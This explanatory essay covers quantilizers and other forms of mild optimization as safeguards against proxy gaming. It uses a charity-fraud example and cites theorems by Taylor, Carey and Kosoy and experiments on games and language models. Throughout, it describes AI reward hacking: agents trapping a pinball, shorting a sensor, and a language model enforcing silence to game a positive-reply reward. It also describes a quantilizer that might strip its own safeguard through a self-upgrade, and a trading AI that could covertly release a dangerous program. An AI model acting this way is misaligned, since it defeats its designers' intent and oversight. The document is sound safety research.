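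For the charity's AI, this approach would help only if the fraud might fail. Suppose the fraud has a 50% chance of raising $1 million and otherwise raises nothing, while an honest plan has a 90% chance of raising $25,000. An AI that assigns nearly the same value to all sums above $20,000 would choose the honest plan, while one that maximizes expected proceeds would choose the fraud. But if both plans were certain to work, even the first AI would choose the fraud, because it assigns a slightly higher value to the larger sum.

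### What a lower standard does achieve

A maximizer has to take the top-ranked plan. A threshold removes that requirement, so the AI can take a mild plan, but something else has to determine whether it does.

Suppose the charity lowers its threshold from $20,000, which 100 of the 1,000 plans reach, to $10,000, which 500 reach. If an AI picks an acceptable plan at random, with each equally likely, the optimization pressure falls from 10 to 2, and the expected harm falls too. An AI that takes the top-ranked plan commits the fraud under either threshold. Lowering the standard therefore makes an AI milder only if it already chooses mildly among acceptable plans.

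A threshold in an AI works much like Slote's moral permission, which leaves a volunteer free to do more than the minimum. That freedom is harmless when the better plan is honest, but a threshold can also let dishonest plans through, so designers have to add a rule for choosing among the plans that pass. A quantilizer chooses at random, while aspiration-based designs can apply separate safety criteria.

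## How does a quantilizer limit optimization, and what does it guarantee?

A quantilizer limits how much more likely it is to choose any action than a trusted source would be. Jessica Taylor, who presented the design at a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society, proved that this limit bounds the expected harm and that no other rule with the same bound gets a higher expected score.

### The procedure

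A quantilizer makes a choice in four steps:

1. Take a base distribution, which gives each available action a a probability B(a).
2. Rank the actions by expected score, highest first.
3. Go down the ranking, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches q. Discard the rest.
4. Draw one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The fraction q is a share of the probability, which may differ from the share of the actions. The two shares are equal for the charity with 1,000 equally likely plans. But suppose an AI quantilizes with q = 0.2 for a smaller charity with five plans, some of which a typical fundraiser would be more likely to use than others.

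| Plan, from highest score to lowest | Base probability | Part kept | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Auction | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Dinner | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Raffle | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Letters | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The fraud and the auction account for only 0.10 of the probability, so the quantilizer takes another 0.10, half of the dinner's share, to reach 0.2. It then divides each part by 0.2 so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

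A quantilizer measures plans by probability, so thinking of more strange plans doesn't make it more likely to choose one. The AI might think of a million ways to defraud donors, but if a typical fundraiser had only a 0.01 chance of using any of them, the quantilizer would have at most a 0.05 chance of doing so. MIRI gives the example of an AI told to reduce cancer rates, which could do it by making people die of something else first. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose that plan, however well it scores, if the base distribution gives it a very low probability.

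With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it behaves more like a maximizer that considers only actions with nonzero probability under that distribution.

When q is moderate, an AI could quantilize by sampling. For q = 0.1, it could draw 10,000 actions from the base distribution, score them all, and pick one at random from the best 1,000. For a q of one in a trillion, it would have to draw trillions of actions, which might be impossible. In that case it would need to search directly for high-scoring actions, and how to do that while keeping the probabilities right is much less clear. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

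### The cost bound

Let P(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. If the quantilizer keeps an action's whole share, P(a) is B(a)/q. If it keeps only part of the share, as with the dinner, P(a) is smaller, and if it discards the action, P(a) is zero. So for every action:

P(a) ≤ B(a)/q

In other words, the quantilizer's optimization pressure is at most 1/q.

Now let c(a) be the expected harm of action a, which can be zero but not negative. One way to define it is as the amount by which the action leaves things worse than if the AI had done nothing. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives the cost bound:

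Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a) × c(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of drawing an action from the base distribution. To rely on this bound, the designers only need to know that actions drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average, not which actions are harmful or how harmful they are.

In the 1,000-plan example, the expected harm is 1 for the base distribution and 10 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer draws from the top 10 plans, so it has a 10% chance of choosing the fraud and an expected harm of 100. Each quantilizer's expected harm is exactly 1/q times that of the base distribution because the fraud ranks first. If the fraud ranked 500th, both quantilizers would always avoid it, and their expected harm would be below the bound.

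The bound applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out a disaster. An expected harm of 100 here means a 10% chance of doing the full 1,000 units. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely to be safe, although nobody has checked it.

That comparison assumes that harmful plans are rare among the top-ranked ones. Suppose instead that all of the top 10 plans were frauds that did 1,000 units of harm each. The base distribution would have an expected harm of 10, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would be certain to do 1,000 units of harm. This satisfies the cost bound, which allows up to 100 times the base distribution's expected harm. So the bound is reassuring only if the base distribution is very safe, and whether ordinary human behaviour is safe enough is a separate question.

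### Why no other rule scores higher

Many rules satisfy the cost bound. One is to ignore the scores and imitate the base distribution, but then the AI is no more useful than the people it imitates. Taylor's optimality result shows that no rule satisfying the bound for every non-negative cost function has a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

The first of the proof's two steps shows that any such rule must respect the same ceiling as the quantilizer. For any action a, we can choose a cost function that assigns a harm of 1 to a and 0 to every other action. The rule's expected harm is then its probability of taking that action, P(a), and the base distribution's expected harm is B(a). The cost bound therefore becomes P(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every action a.

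The second step finds the highest expected score that the ceilings allow. If a rule gives some probability to a lower-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is still below its ceiling, moving a little probability to the higher-scoring action raises the expected score and breaks no ceiling. The best rule therefore raises the top-ranked action to its ceiling, then the second-ranked, and so on, until the probabilities add up to 1. The quantilizer assigns probability in this way, and the last action to receive any may get less than its ceiling allows.

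The AI that takes the highest-scoring plan from a random batch of 100 has about a 10% chance of committing the fraud, the same as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. At that level of risk, the quantilizer chooses better plans, with an average rank of 5.5 compared with about 10 for the other AI.

The result assumes that the bound must hold for every cost function. If the designers knew which plan was the fraud, they could remove it and take the best of the other 999. Quantilizing is the best response only for designers who know that the base distribution does little harm but know nothing about which plans cause that harm.

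### If an adversary placed the harm

The same result can also be interpreted in terms of an adversary who sees the AI's rule and then decides how much hidden harm each action will do. The adversary can put the harm anywhere, as long as the expected harm under the base distribution is at most some amount k.

The adversary maximizes expected harm by putting all the harm on the action whose probability the rule has raised by the largest factor. It gives that action a harm of k/B(a), which uses up the whole allowance. The AI takes the action with probability P(a), so the expected harm is k × P(a)/B(a). The worst-case expected harm of any rule is therefore k times its optimization pressure.

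A rule's guaranteed value is its expected score minus this worst-case harm. For any pressure, the quantilizer has the highest expected score, so the rule with the best guarantee is always a quantilizer with some value of q. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends quantilization to sequences of choices and starts from the same kind of assumption. It sets k at 1 and maximizes expected score within a limit on the unknown harm.

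With k = 1, the adversary has 1,000 units of harm to distribute among the charity's 1,000 plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses each of the top 100 plans 1% of the time. The adversary could put all 1,000 units on one of those plans, or 10 units on each of them. Either way the expected harm is 10, and no other arrangement causes more.

An AI that always takes the fiftieth-ranked plan does much worse, because the adversary would put all 1,000 units on that plan. Its worst-case harm is therefore the same as a maximizer's. Always taking the fiftieth plan would avoid the fraud, since nobody actually places harms to defeat the AI and the fraud ranks first for a reason. But to rely on this, the designers would have to know that the dangerous plans stop before rank fifty, and the quantilizer's guarantee doesn't require that knowledge.

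Carey uses this argument against a common way of combining imitation with optimization, adding a score for resembling human behaviour to the proxy and maximizing the total. Such an AI prefers ordinary actions, but it can still take the same one every time. If the possible actions form a continuum, like the angles of a robot's joint, each exact action may have a base probability of zero, so an AI that always picks one has no limit on its worst-case loss. The quantilizer avoids this by spreading its choice over many actions.

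Some accounts, including *Embedded Agency*, define the hidden "harm" as the amount by which the proxy overestimates an action's value. If the proxy overestimates by no more than k on average across the base distribution, it overestimates the quantilizer's choices by no more than k/q on average. Under this definition, a plan that hurts nobody but raises less money than the AI predicted would also count as harmful.

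*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, contains a related bound. It assumes that the proxy's error can't exceed some known function of how far the AI's behaviour is from a baseline, so limiting that distance limits how much the proxy can overestimate. The bound follows almost immediately from this assumption. Finding such a function for a real evaluator is harder, and the paper treats it as a separate empirical problem. For quantilizers, if the proxy never underestimates and distance means optimization pressure, the function is k times the pressure, but someone still has to find k.

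A guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. Suppose the charity considers each unit of harm as bad as losing $1,000, and each of the top 100 plans is estimated to raise at least $20,000. With q = 0.1, the worst-case expected harm is equivalent to losing $10,000, so the charity's expected net gain is at least $10,000. With q = 0.01, that harm is equivalent to losing $100,000, so the charity can't be sure that using the AI is better than doing nothing unless the top 10 plans would raise more than that on average. A smaller q gives a higher expected score but can give a worse guarantee, so choosing q is itself a problem.

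### Would a quantilizer build a maximizer?

A satisficer can build a maximizer to reach its target score, but MIRI argues that "maximizing is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize". A quantilizer has to take each action with a certain probability rather than reach a target score, and an AI that always handed its job to a maximizer would get those probabilities wrong.

Suppose a typical fundraiser would hand the job to a maximizer once in a million cases. Even if this option has the highest expected score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will take it at most once in 10,000 cases.

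Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes this as the most important idea in quantilization. In its version, the quantilizer compares outcomes with what would happen if the AI did nothing, and aims for a broad range of good outcomes. It actively avoids actions, such as building a powerful optimizer, that would narrow the future to one outcome, however good that outcome looks.

In Taylor's version, the protection depends on how rarely the trusted source builds maximizers. Suppose 5% of fundraisers leave the choice of plan to software that maximizes proceeds, and that doing so has the highest expected score. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 would then always leave the choice to that software. The bound on expected harm would still hold, but the expected harm of the base distribution would include the harm caused by those maximizers.

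A quantilizer also has no special reason to keep its own rule. *Embedded Agency* raises this objection about an AI that improves itself or builds new agents. Suppose the AI has to choose an upgrade for itself from a base distribution of upgrades that human programmers would write. If 1 programmer in 100 would remove the random draw, and the resulting AI would score higher than the others, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose that upgrade every time. That single change would remove the ceiling from all its later choices.

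These two assessments are compatible. A quantilizer is unlikely to turn itself into a maximizer if such changes are rare enough in the base distribution compared with q. But designers can't assume that a quantilizer will remain one, and an unlikely change might still happen if the AI has many opportunities to make it.

The ceiling also applies to good actions that people rarely take. If a typical scientist has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of choosing the experiment that leads to a cure, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance, even if it can tell which experiment is right. Arbital raises a similar concern that a quantilizer would tend to fall short of a good long-run future if such a future is very improbable as things stand.

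Taylor suggested a partial remedy called "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which the designers would require the AI to have a low impact only within a restricted domain, leaving it freer to optimize elsewhere. MIRI describes this as a way to get more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm. The designers would have to choose a domain that contained the serious harms.

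### When hidden effects can be good

So far the hidden effects have all been bad. Carey's theorems cover cases in which an action can also turn out better than its score. They divide the true value of an action into two parts:

true value = score + hidden value

The base distribution comes from human demonstrations. Carey assumes that the average hidden value of the demonstrations is at least −k, because a teacher can leave things out of the instructions but should then show them in practice. For example, a fundraiser might never tell the AI to be honest but would nearly always behave honestly in front of it.

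Carey then asks which rule has the best guaranteed performance across every hidden value that fits this assumption. The answer depends on how high or low a single action's hidden value can be. In the table, m is a fixed positive number, and "imitation" means drawing an action from the whole base distribution.

| Limit on an action's hidden value | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
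|---|---|---|
| Never above m, but no limit on how bad | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average score − k/q − m(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −m, but no limit on how good | Maximizing or imitation | Highest score − m, or average score of the base distribution − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation | Average score of the base distribution − k |

**Hidden value with an upper limit.** If the limit m is zero, the proxy never underestimates an action, and this is Taylor's original result. If m is positive, the guarantee follows from the cost bound when an action's cost is defined as m minus its hidden value, which can't be negative. The demonstrations have an average cost of at most m + k, so the quantilizer's choices have an average cost of at most (m + k)/q. Rearranging gives the formula in the table.

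Even small hidden benefits can weaken this guarantee a lot. With k = 1, q = 0.1 and no hidden benefits, the quantilizer's average hidden value is at least −10. If each plan can have a hidden benefit of up to 5 units, the guarantee falls to −55, because benefits can offset a larger harm in the average. Suppose 999 plans each have a hidden benefit of 5 and the top-ranked fraud does 5,995 units of harm. The average across all 1,000 plans is still −1. But a quantilizer that draws from the top 100 keeps the fraud and only 99 of the beneficial plans, so its average is −55.

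When hidden harm is limited, a quantilizer gives up some of the score and may get no protection in return. Suppose no plan can do more than 50 units of hidden harm, but hidden benefits have no limit. The adversary could put 50 units of harm on each of the top 100 plans and spread 4,000 units of benefit over the other 900, which keeps the average for the whole list at −1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses only from the top 100, so it is certain to do 50 units of harm. A maximizer can't do more harm than that, and it raises more money. Imitation raises less, but its average hidden value is at least −1.

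Carey's proof covers every other rule too. Any rule can be split into a part that copies the base distribution and a remainder that never takes at least one of the demonstrated actions. The adversary can make everything in the remainder as harmful as the limit allows and put the compensating benefits on a demonstrated action outside it. The rule's worst case is then a weighted average of what the two parts achieve, so it can't be better than the worst cases of both maximizing and imitation. The designers might as well use whichever of those has the better guarantee.

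If hidden value has no limits, no quantilizer with q below 1 has any guarantee. Any rule other than imitation takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often, so the adversary can put a huge harm on the first and a huge benefit on the second. In the charity's case, the top-ranked fraud might do 1,000,000 units of harm while the bottom-ranked plan does 999,000 units of good, which keeps the average at −1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never takes the bottom-ranked plan but has a 1% chance of committing the fraud, for an expected harm of 10,000. The adversary can make the harm and the benefit as large as they like.

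These results compare worst cases, so they don't predict which rule will do best on a given task. Carey concluded that quantilization gives useful guarantees only when hidden value has an upper limit, but that it might help in practice in many other cases. In Carey's experiments, quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximize the proxy, even where the theorems gave no guarantee.

An upper limit on the benefit missing from the score is most plausible for narrow tasks. If an AI only chooses the wording of a fundraising letter, the designers can be fairly confident that no version has an enormous unscored benefit. They could be much less confident about an AI that acts freely in the world for years.

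### Ordinary actions with very large effects

Taylor had already noticed the related problem that quantilizers can behave badly if the ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected value. For example, a phone call to a donor can change whom the donor meets that day and, generations later, which people exist. Some ordinary calls might therefore do enormous good in the long run, and others enormous harm.

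Suppose half of the charity's 1,000 plans would each do a million units of good in this way and the other half a million units of harm. A human who picks plans at random does as much good as harm on average. But if the designers count only the harm, as the cost bound does, the base distribution has an expected harm of 500,000. A quantilizer with q of 0.5 or less could then choose a harmful plan every time without exceeding the bound. If the designers count the good as well, the expected net harm is zero, but the cost bound no longer applies because some of the costs are negative, and the quantilizer could still choose the harmful plans without the beneficial ones that offset them.

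For this to happen, the effects have to be partly predictable. Harm here means expected harm, so if nobody could tell which calls would turn out well, they would all have an expected effect near zero. A very capable AI might be able to tell. Harmful plans would also have to be more common near the top of the ranking than elsewhere. If a plan's proceeds were unrelated to its distant effects, the top 100 plans would include about the same share of harmful ones as the whole list, and drawing from them would be no worse on average than copying the human.

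However, the designers can't simply assume that high proceeds are unrelated to harms no one has thought to look for. The fraud ranks first because deceiving people is a good way to raise money, and those harms could be connected to high proceeds in a similar way.

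## Does the limit hold when choices are repeated?

Quantilizing each choice separately does not limit how hard an AI optimizes over a series of choices. The cost bound covers only a single draw. If the AI draws again every month, the factors by which it favours high-scoring actions can multiply, so a year of fairly ordinary choices can form a plan that a trusted human would almost never follow.

### Two draws or one

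Taylor illustrated this in 2015 with two identical games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 0.125.

An AI that quantilizes the two games separately always names numbers between 0.875 and 1. A player drawing from the base distribution has a 1 in 8 chance of naming a number in that range in one game and a 1 in 64 chance of doing so in both. If harm occurs only when both numbers fall in that range, the AI is certain to cause it, so its expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution.

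The AI could instead rank pairs of numbers by their total and draw one pair from the top eighth, where the total is at least 1.5. This raises no pair's probability more than eightfold. The AI then causes the harm 1 time in 8, which is 8 times as often as under the base distribution.

The joint draw has a lower average score than separate draws, about 1.67 compared with 1.875. But separate draws would need a q of about 0.35 in each game to meet the same eightfold limit, which would lower their average to 1.65. The joint draw therefore scores higher for a given overall limit.

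With n separate draws, the probability of a series of actions can rise by a factor of up to (1/q)ⁿ. If the charity's AI picks a plan every month with q = 0.1, that factor can reach a trillion within a year. To limit the year's factor to 10 with separate draws, the charity would have to set q at about 0.83. The AI would then discard only the lowest-scoring 17% of plans and do little better than a typical fundraiser. Drawing the year's plans jointly makes better use of the same limit, but the AI would have to settle all the plans, or at least a rule for choosing them, in January.

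### When harms add up

The guarantee still holds for separate draws if the total harm is the sum of the harm each action does on its own. Each month's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, so the same is true of the total. In the fundraising case, the AI's expected harm over a year is 120 and the human's is 12, a ratio of 10, as before.

However, both chances of fraud still grow over time. After 100 months, the AI has a 63% chance of having committed the fraud at least once, compared with about 10% for the human.

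The assumption that harms add up fails when the harm lies in a pattern of choices. Taylor imagined an AI that buys or sells one Google share every minute, where the base distribution gives each a 50% chance. Another computer happens to record every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the trading AI times its sales to spell out the code of a dangerous AI, it releases that AI. No single trade is harmful, and the trading AI has at most doubled the probability of each one. If harms did add up, it would be at most twice as dangerous as a trader tossing a coin.

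Taylor noted that an AI quantilizing each trade independently would not do this, and thought that independent quantilization was usually safe. The example shows that the assumption is too weak to rule out a catastrophe. Taylor left open whether another assumption could allow separate draws while forbidding the trader's scheme.

Patterns of choices can also cause harm in more ordinary ways. Suppose a typical fundraiser has a 1 in 10 chance of phoning a generous, lonely widower each week, and phoning him is always expected to raise the most money. An AI that quantilizes each week's call with q = 0.1 will phone him every week. One call does him no harm, but 52 in a year might empty his savings. The chance that a typical fundraiser would make all 52 calls is 1 in 10⁵².

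*Completion vs Optimality* (2026) describes other decisions with this structure, including doses of a long-term medicine, heavy use of a part that wears out, and a bricklayer's physical effort over a career. In these cases the damage builds up until it ends the process, and the steps have no separate harms that a designer could add up.

### Choosing once and keeping to it

An agent can avoid compounding its draws by drawing only once. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied such an agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. It moves between situations, called states, and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In a few "corrupt" states, the observed reward differs from the true one. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

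Their simplest quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward above a threshold, picks one at random, and stays there. The guarantee for this agent requires four assumptions:

- At most a known number of states are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- It can stay in any state it likes.
- High true rewards are common, so that at least half the states have a true reward of at least 0.5, at least a tenth have 0.9, and so on.

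Suppose 1 state in 1,000 is corrupt. The best threshold is about 0.97, and at least 32 states reach it. At worst, one of these is corrupt and worth nothing. The agent therefore averages at least 0.97 × 31/32, or about 0.94, and loses at most about 0.06 compared with an agent that knew the true rewards. In general, if a fraction f of the states is corrupt, the loss is at most 1 − (1 − √f)². Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent maximizing observed reward can lose almost everything under the same assumptions, provided at least two states may be corrupt. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can also lose almost everything.

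This guarantee covers the long-run average, so it doesn't cover what happens while the agent is exploring. An agent that must visit every state once will visit the disastrous ones too. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that agents outside toy problems usually can't stay in one state and keep collecting reward.

When the agent has to keep moving, it needs to choose a policy, a rule for what to do in every state. Drawing at random from the highest-scoring policies may not help, because they may all get their reward from the same corrupt state. The charity would have this problem if the fraud raised so much money that every schedule containing it outranked every schedule without it. Over 100 months, nearly 10% of a typical fundraiser's possible schedules contain the fraud at least once. An AI that drew one schedule from the top tenth would therefore have about a 95% chance of committing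 the fraud at least once, compared with 63% for separate monthly draws. The expected number of frauds is 1 in both cases, so the cost bound still holds. But over a long enough period, even trusted behaviour is likely to include something terrible, so capping the AI's risk at a multiple of that probability gives little protection.

Everitt and colleagues' general agent chooses among policies that get their rewards from different states, and favours those that get rewards from many states. Its guarantee is weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards. The agent would also have to estimate the value of every possible policy, so they offered it only as a theoretical construction.

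They tested the simpler idea in a small grid with one corrupt square and one, two or four good squares. The corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, while each good square was worth 0.9. With four good squares, a standard learning agent earned an average true reward of 0.01, while quantilizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77. With one good square, the quantilizing agents earned 0.05 to 0.38. Results varied widely between runs, as one would expect from an agent that picks a square at random once and stays there. With four good squares and one corrupt one, about a fifth of the runs should stay on the corrupt square.

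Redrawing every day would give the same average but spread the time on the corrupt square across more of the runs. This would be safer if only a long stay did damage, but if a single visit were fatal, ten independent draws would raise the chance of death from 20% to 89%.

### Limiting where the AI ends up

Kosoy's quantilal control limits how often an AI reaches each state. Hidden harm attaches to states, and the policy maximizes

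average score − k × (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s)).

Here Z(s) is the share of time the AI spends in state s, with later times counting for less, and Z₀(s) is the share under a trusted policy. The second term is the worst-case harm from the single-choice problem, with states in place of actions and the same limit k on hidden harm.

If the state records how many times the AI has phoned the widower this year, quantilal control would discourage the 52 calls, because a typical fundraiser almost never makes that many. The AI doesn't need to remember anything beyond the current state if the weight on later times shrinks at a constant rate. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) also showed that a computer can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the size of the problem.

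Quantilal control still assumes that harms add up, but over states instead of actions. To cover the stock-trading case, the state would have to include the whole record of trades, and a million trades have 2^1,000,000 possible records. Even a method whose computation grows manageably with the number of states can't handle that many. Kosoy's version also requires the AI to know in advance how its actions affect the world.

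*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about training. Developers often penalize an AI for choosing differently from a trusted policy in each state. One simulation modeled diabetes treatment with a proxy that gave too much weight to the price of insulin. An AI could stay close to the trusted policy at every step by giving slightly less insulin each time, and the patient's glucose would still drift far outside the healthy range. With the best penalty on individual choices, the AI scored about −73,000 on the true objective, no better than the trusted policy. With a penalty on the states it reached and the actions it took there, it scored about −48,000. Training directly on the true objective gave −43,000.

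Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a guarantee for the second kind of penalty:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Gains are measured relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations of the rewards seen under it. The term r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under that policy, and χ² is the average factor by which the AI has raised the frequency of the states and actions it reaches, minus 1. If the correlation is 0.8, the proxy gain is 2 and the average factor is 5, the true gain is at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1. They proved that almost all penalties on individual choices are unable to give such a guarantee.

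Such a penalty can also block real improvements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that in many grid-world tests no penalty weight ranked the best honest policy above both the safe starting policy and a cheating one. Suppose an honest improvement gains 10 points at a distance of 5 from the safe policy, and cheating gains 30 at a distance of 10. The improvement outscores the safe policy only if the weight is below 2 and outscores cheating only if the weight is above 4, so no weight ranks it first.

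### Long answers from language models

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, so developers face the same choice between limiting each piece and limiting the whole. One common method, best-of-n, draws n candidates from a base distribution and takes the one with the highest score, which raises any answer's probability by a factor of at most n. If a developer applies it separately to each of 20 blocks of text with n = 10, the factor for the whole answer can reach 10²⁰. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) makes the same point by noting that choosing block by block in effect scores exponentially many complete answers. For image generators, *CoDe* (2025) gives an upper bound on the KL divergence from the base model that is proportional to the number of blocks. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor, so adding divergences corresponds to multiplying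 factors.

Limiting divergence over the whole conversation is better but may not be enough. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They gave it a fixed budget for KL divergence from the base model over the entire conversation. The model used most of the budget early on to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything, because an empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. The base model then predicted that the silence would continue, so maintaining it used almost none of the remaining budget. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the average budget per word was smaller. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to count total divergence.

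### Good enough each time, or good enough overall?

Moral permissions also apply repeatedly. Suppose that every month a volunteer chooses a plan that raises $20,000 over one that would raise $25,000. If each choice is permissible, the volunteer can permissibly forgo $2.4 million over forty years. If $5,000 saves a life, that money would save 480 lives. It is much harder to call the results good enough over forty years than in any one month.

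Judging each act separately can also make morality extremely demanding, a problem Garrett Cullity discusses in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004). If it is wrong to refuse a small sacrifice that would save a life, it also seems wrong to refuse the next one, and the one after that, until the giver has very little left. The alternative is to ask whether a person's sacrifices together are already as much as morality can require.

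Travis Timmerman's 2015 case supports looking at the whole series of choices. A woman called Lisa passes ponds full of drowning children every day for the rest of her life, and saving each child costs her $200. Timmerman thinks it is permissible for her to let a child drown at least once to keep something she cares about. He uses the case against Peter Singer's argument for giving to charity, which relies on our certainty that it would be wrong to walk past a single drowning child.

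But a standard for whole lives can excuse too much on a particular day. Someone who has given generously for thirty years still shouldn't walk past a drowning child to keep their shoes dry. It seems more plausible that morality sets a minimum for each act as well as a standard for a whole life. Similarly, an AI with only a total limit can use up its whole allowance at one moment, as the silent teacher nearly did. Designers could limit each choice as well as the total.

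The volunteer's shortfall grows roughly in proportion to the number of months, anyone who keeps accounts can see it, and later gifts can make up some of the money. But the probability of a harmful pattern can grow exponentially with the number of choices an AI makes, and designers who don't know which patterns are harmful have no similar total to check.

A good record also gives the volunteer more freedom and the AI less. If sacrifices count together, a volunteer who has already given a great deal is allowed to do less next month, whereas an AI that has used its whole allowance for choosing high-scoring plans has to go back to choosing as a typical fundraiser would.

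## What have experiments on limited optimization found?

A quantilizer's guarantee applies when the quantilizer samples exactly from the top fraction of a known base distribution. In practice, developers have only samples of trusted behaviour and a model that imitates it imperfectly. Researchers have therefore tested how much of the benefit remains under these conditions, first in simple games and later in language models.

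### Three games with misleading scores

In 2019, Carey gave agents a misleading score to pursue in each of three computer games, and judged them by a different one.

| Game | Proxy | True score | What the maximizer did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far to the right the car is | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line | 901 |
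| Hopper | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball, which kept bouncing and scoring | 380 |

To build a quantilizer from the demonstrations, which were recordings of people playing, Carey ranked the recorded games by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate the players in them. Carey ranked whole games rather than single moves, so the selection happened once per game and did not compound with every move. Carey tried values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01 and compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the recordings and a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy.

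In all three games, the maximizer earned a high proxy score but a low true score, and the quantilizers beat it. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the imitator, but those with a larger q were not much better than the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which overstates the results because the imitator was one of the baselines.

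In two of the three games, copying all the human players worked best, and using the proxy to choose which playthroughs to copy made results slightly worse. Most of the protection seems to have come simply from imitating people.

Carey's theorems suggested that quantilizers would do best in Video Pinball. It is the only one of the three games in which hidden value has an upper limit, because the proxy leaves out only a penalty, and so the only one in which a quantilizer has a guarantee. A shortage of data might explain the disappointing result in Video Pinball. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer had only about 4 recordings to learn from there, compared with about 38 in Hopper. Lowering q in Video Pinball did not clearly raise the proxy score, so the networks had apparently not learned what made the best recordings good.

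The Hopper agents also departed from the theory. A quantilizer would have drawn one movement at random from those the network predicted, but at each moment these agents moved every joint by the average of the predictions, which can be a movement no player ever made. The cost bound therefore does not strictly apply to these agents, although they were quantilization's clearest success.

### Best-of-n is close to a quantilizer

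Developers of language models already use a rule that behaves much like a quantilizer. Best-of-n can choose an answer only if that answer is among its n candidates. Each candidate has a probability B(a) of being answer a, so the probability that at least one of them is a can't exceed n × B(a). Therefore, for every answer:

P(a) ≤ n × B(a)

This is the quantilizer's upper bound with n in place of 1/q, so by the same argument the expected harm of best-of-n is at most n times that of the base distribution.

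*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives the exact probability, assuming that no two answers have the same score:

P(a) = F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ

Here F(a) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) is the probability that it scores lower than a. In the fundraising case, the fraud ranks first, so F is 1 and F⁻ is 0.999. With n = 10, the AI commits the fraud with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or just under 1%. The expected harm is about 10, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

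With best-of-10, however, a plan's chance of being chosen rises gradually with its rank, and about 35% of the time none of the ten candidates is in the quantilizer's top 100. Best-of-10 therefore chooses worse plans on average than a quantilizer with the same risk of fraud, as did the AI that took the best plan from a random batch.

Best-of-n with n = 10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 both make the fraud about ten times as likely, but they differ in KL divergence, which researchers usually use to measure how far best-of-n departs from the base model. The divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for n = 10, while the quantilizer's is ln 10, or about 2.3. A designer who compared only the divergences would wrongly conclude that best-of-n is safer.

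*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proved that that formula for best-of-n, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely answers, best-of-n can at most choose the better one every time, however many candidates it draws. This doubles that answer's probability and gives a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas the formula keeps growing with n.

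Best-of-n requires only samples and scores, so it is much easier to use than a quantilizer with a very small q. But its base distribution is the language model's output, and developers normally choose n for quality and cost, without considering how much harm a typical answer does.

### When more selection makes answers worse

Drawing more candidates brings smaller and smaller gains, while the risk of picking a harmful one keeps growing. Suppose the estimated proceeds of the charity's plans rise evenly from nothing for the lowest-ranked plan to $25,000 for the fraud, and the charity counts each unit of harm as a loss of $1,000. Best-of-n then raises about $25,000 × n/(n + 1) on average and does about $1,000 × n of harm. The net gain rises from $11,500 with one candidate to $16,000 with four. It falls below $13,000 with ten candidates and almost to zero with 24. (The best quantilizer here,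 with q at about 0.28, would gain about $17,900.)

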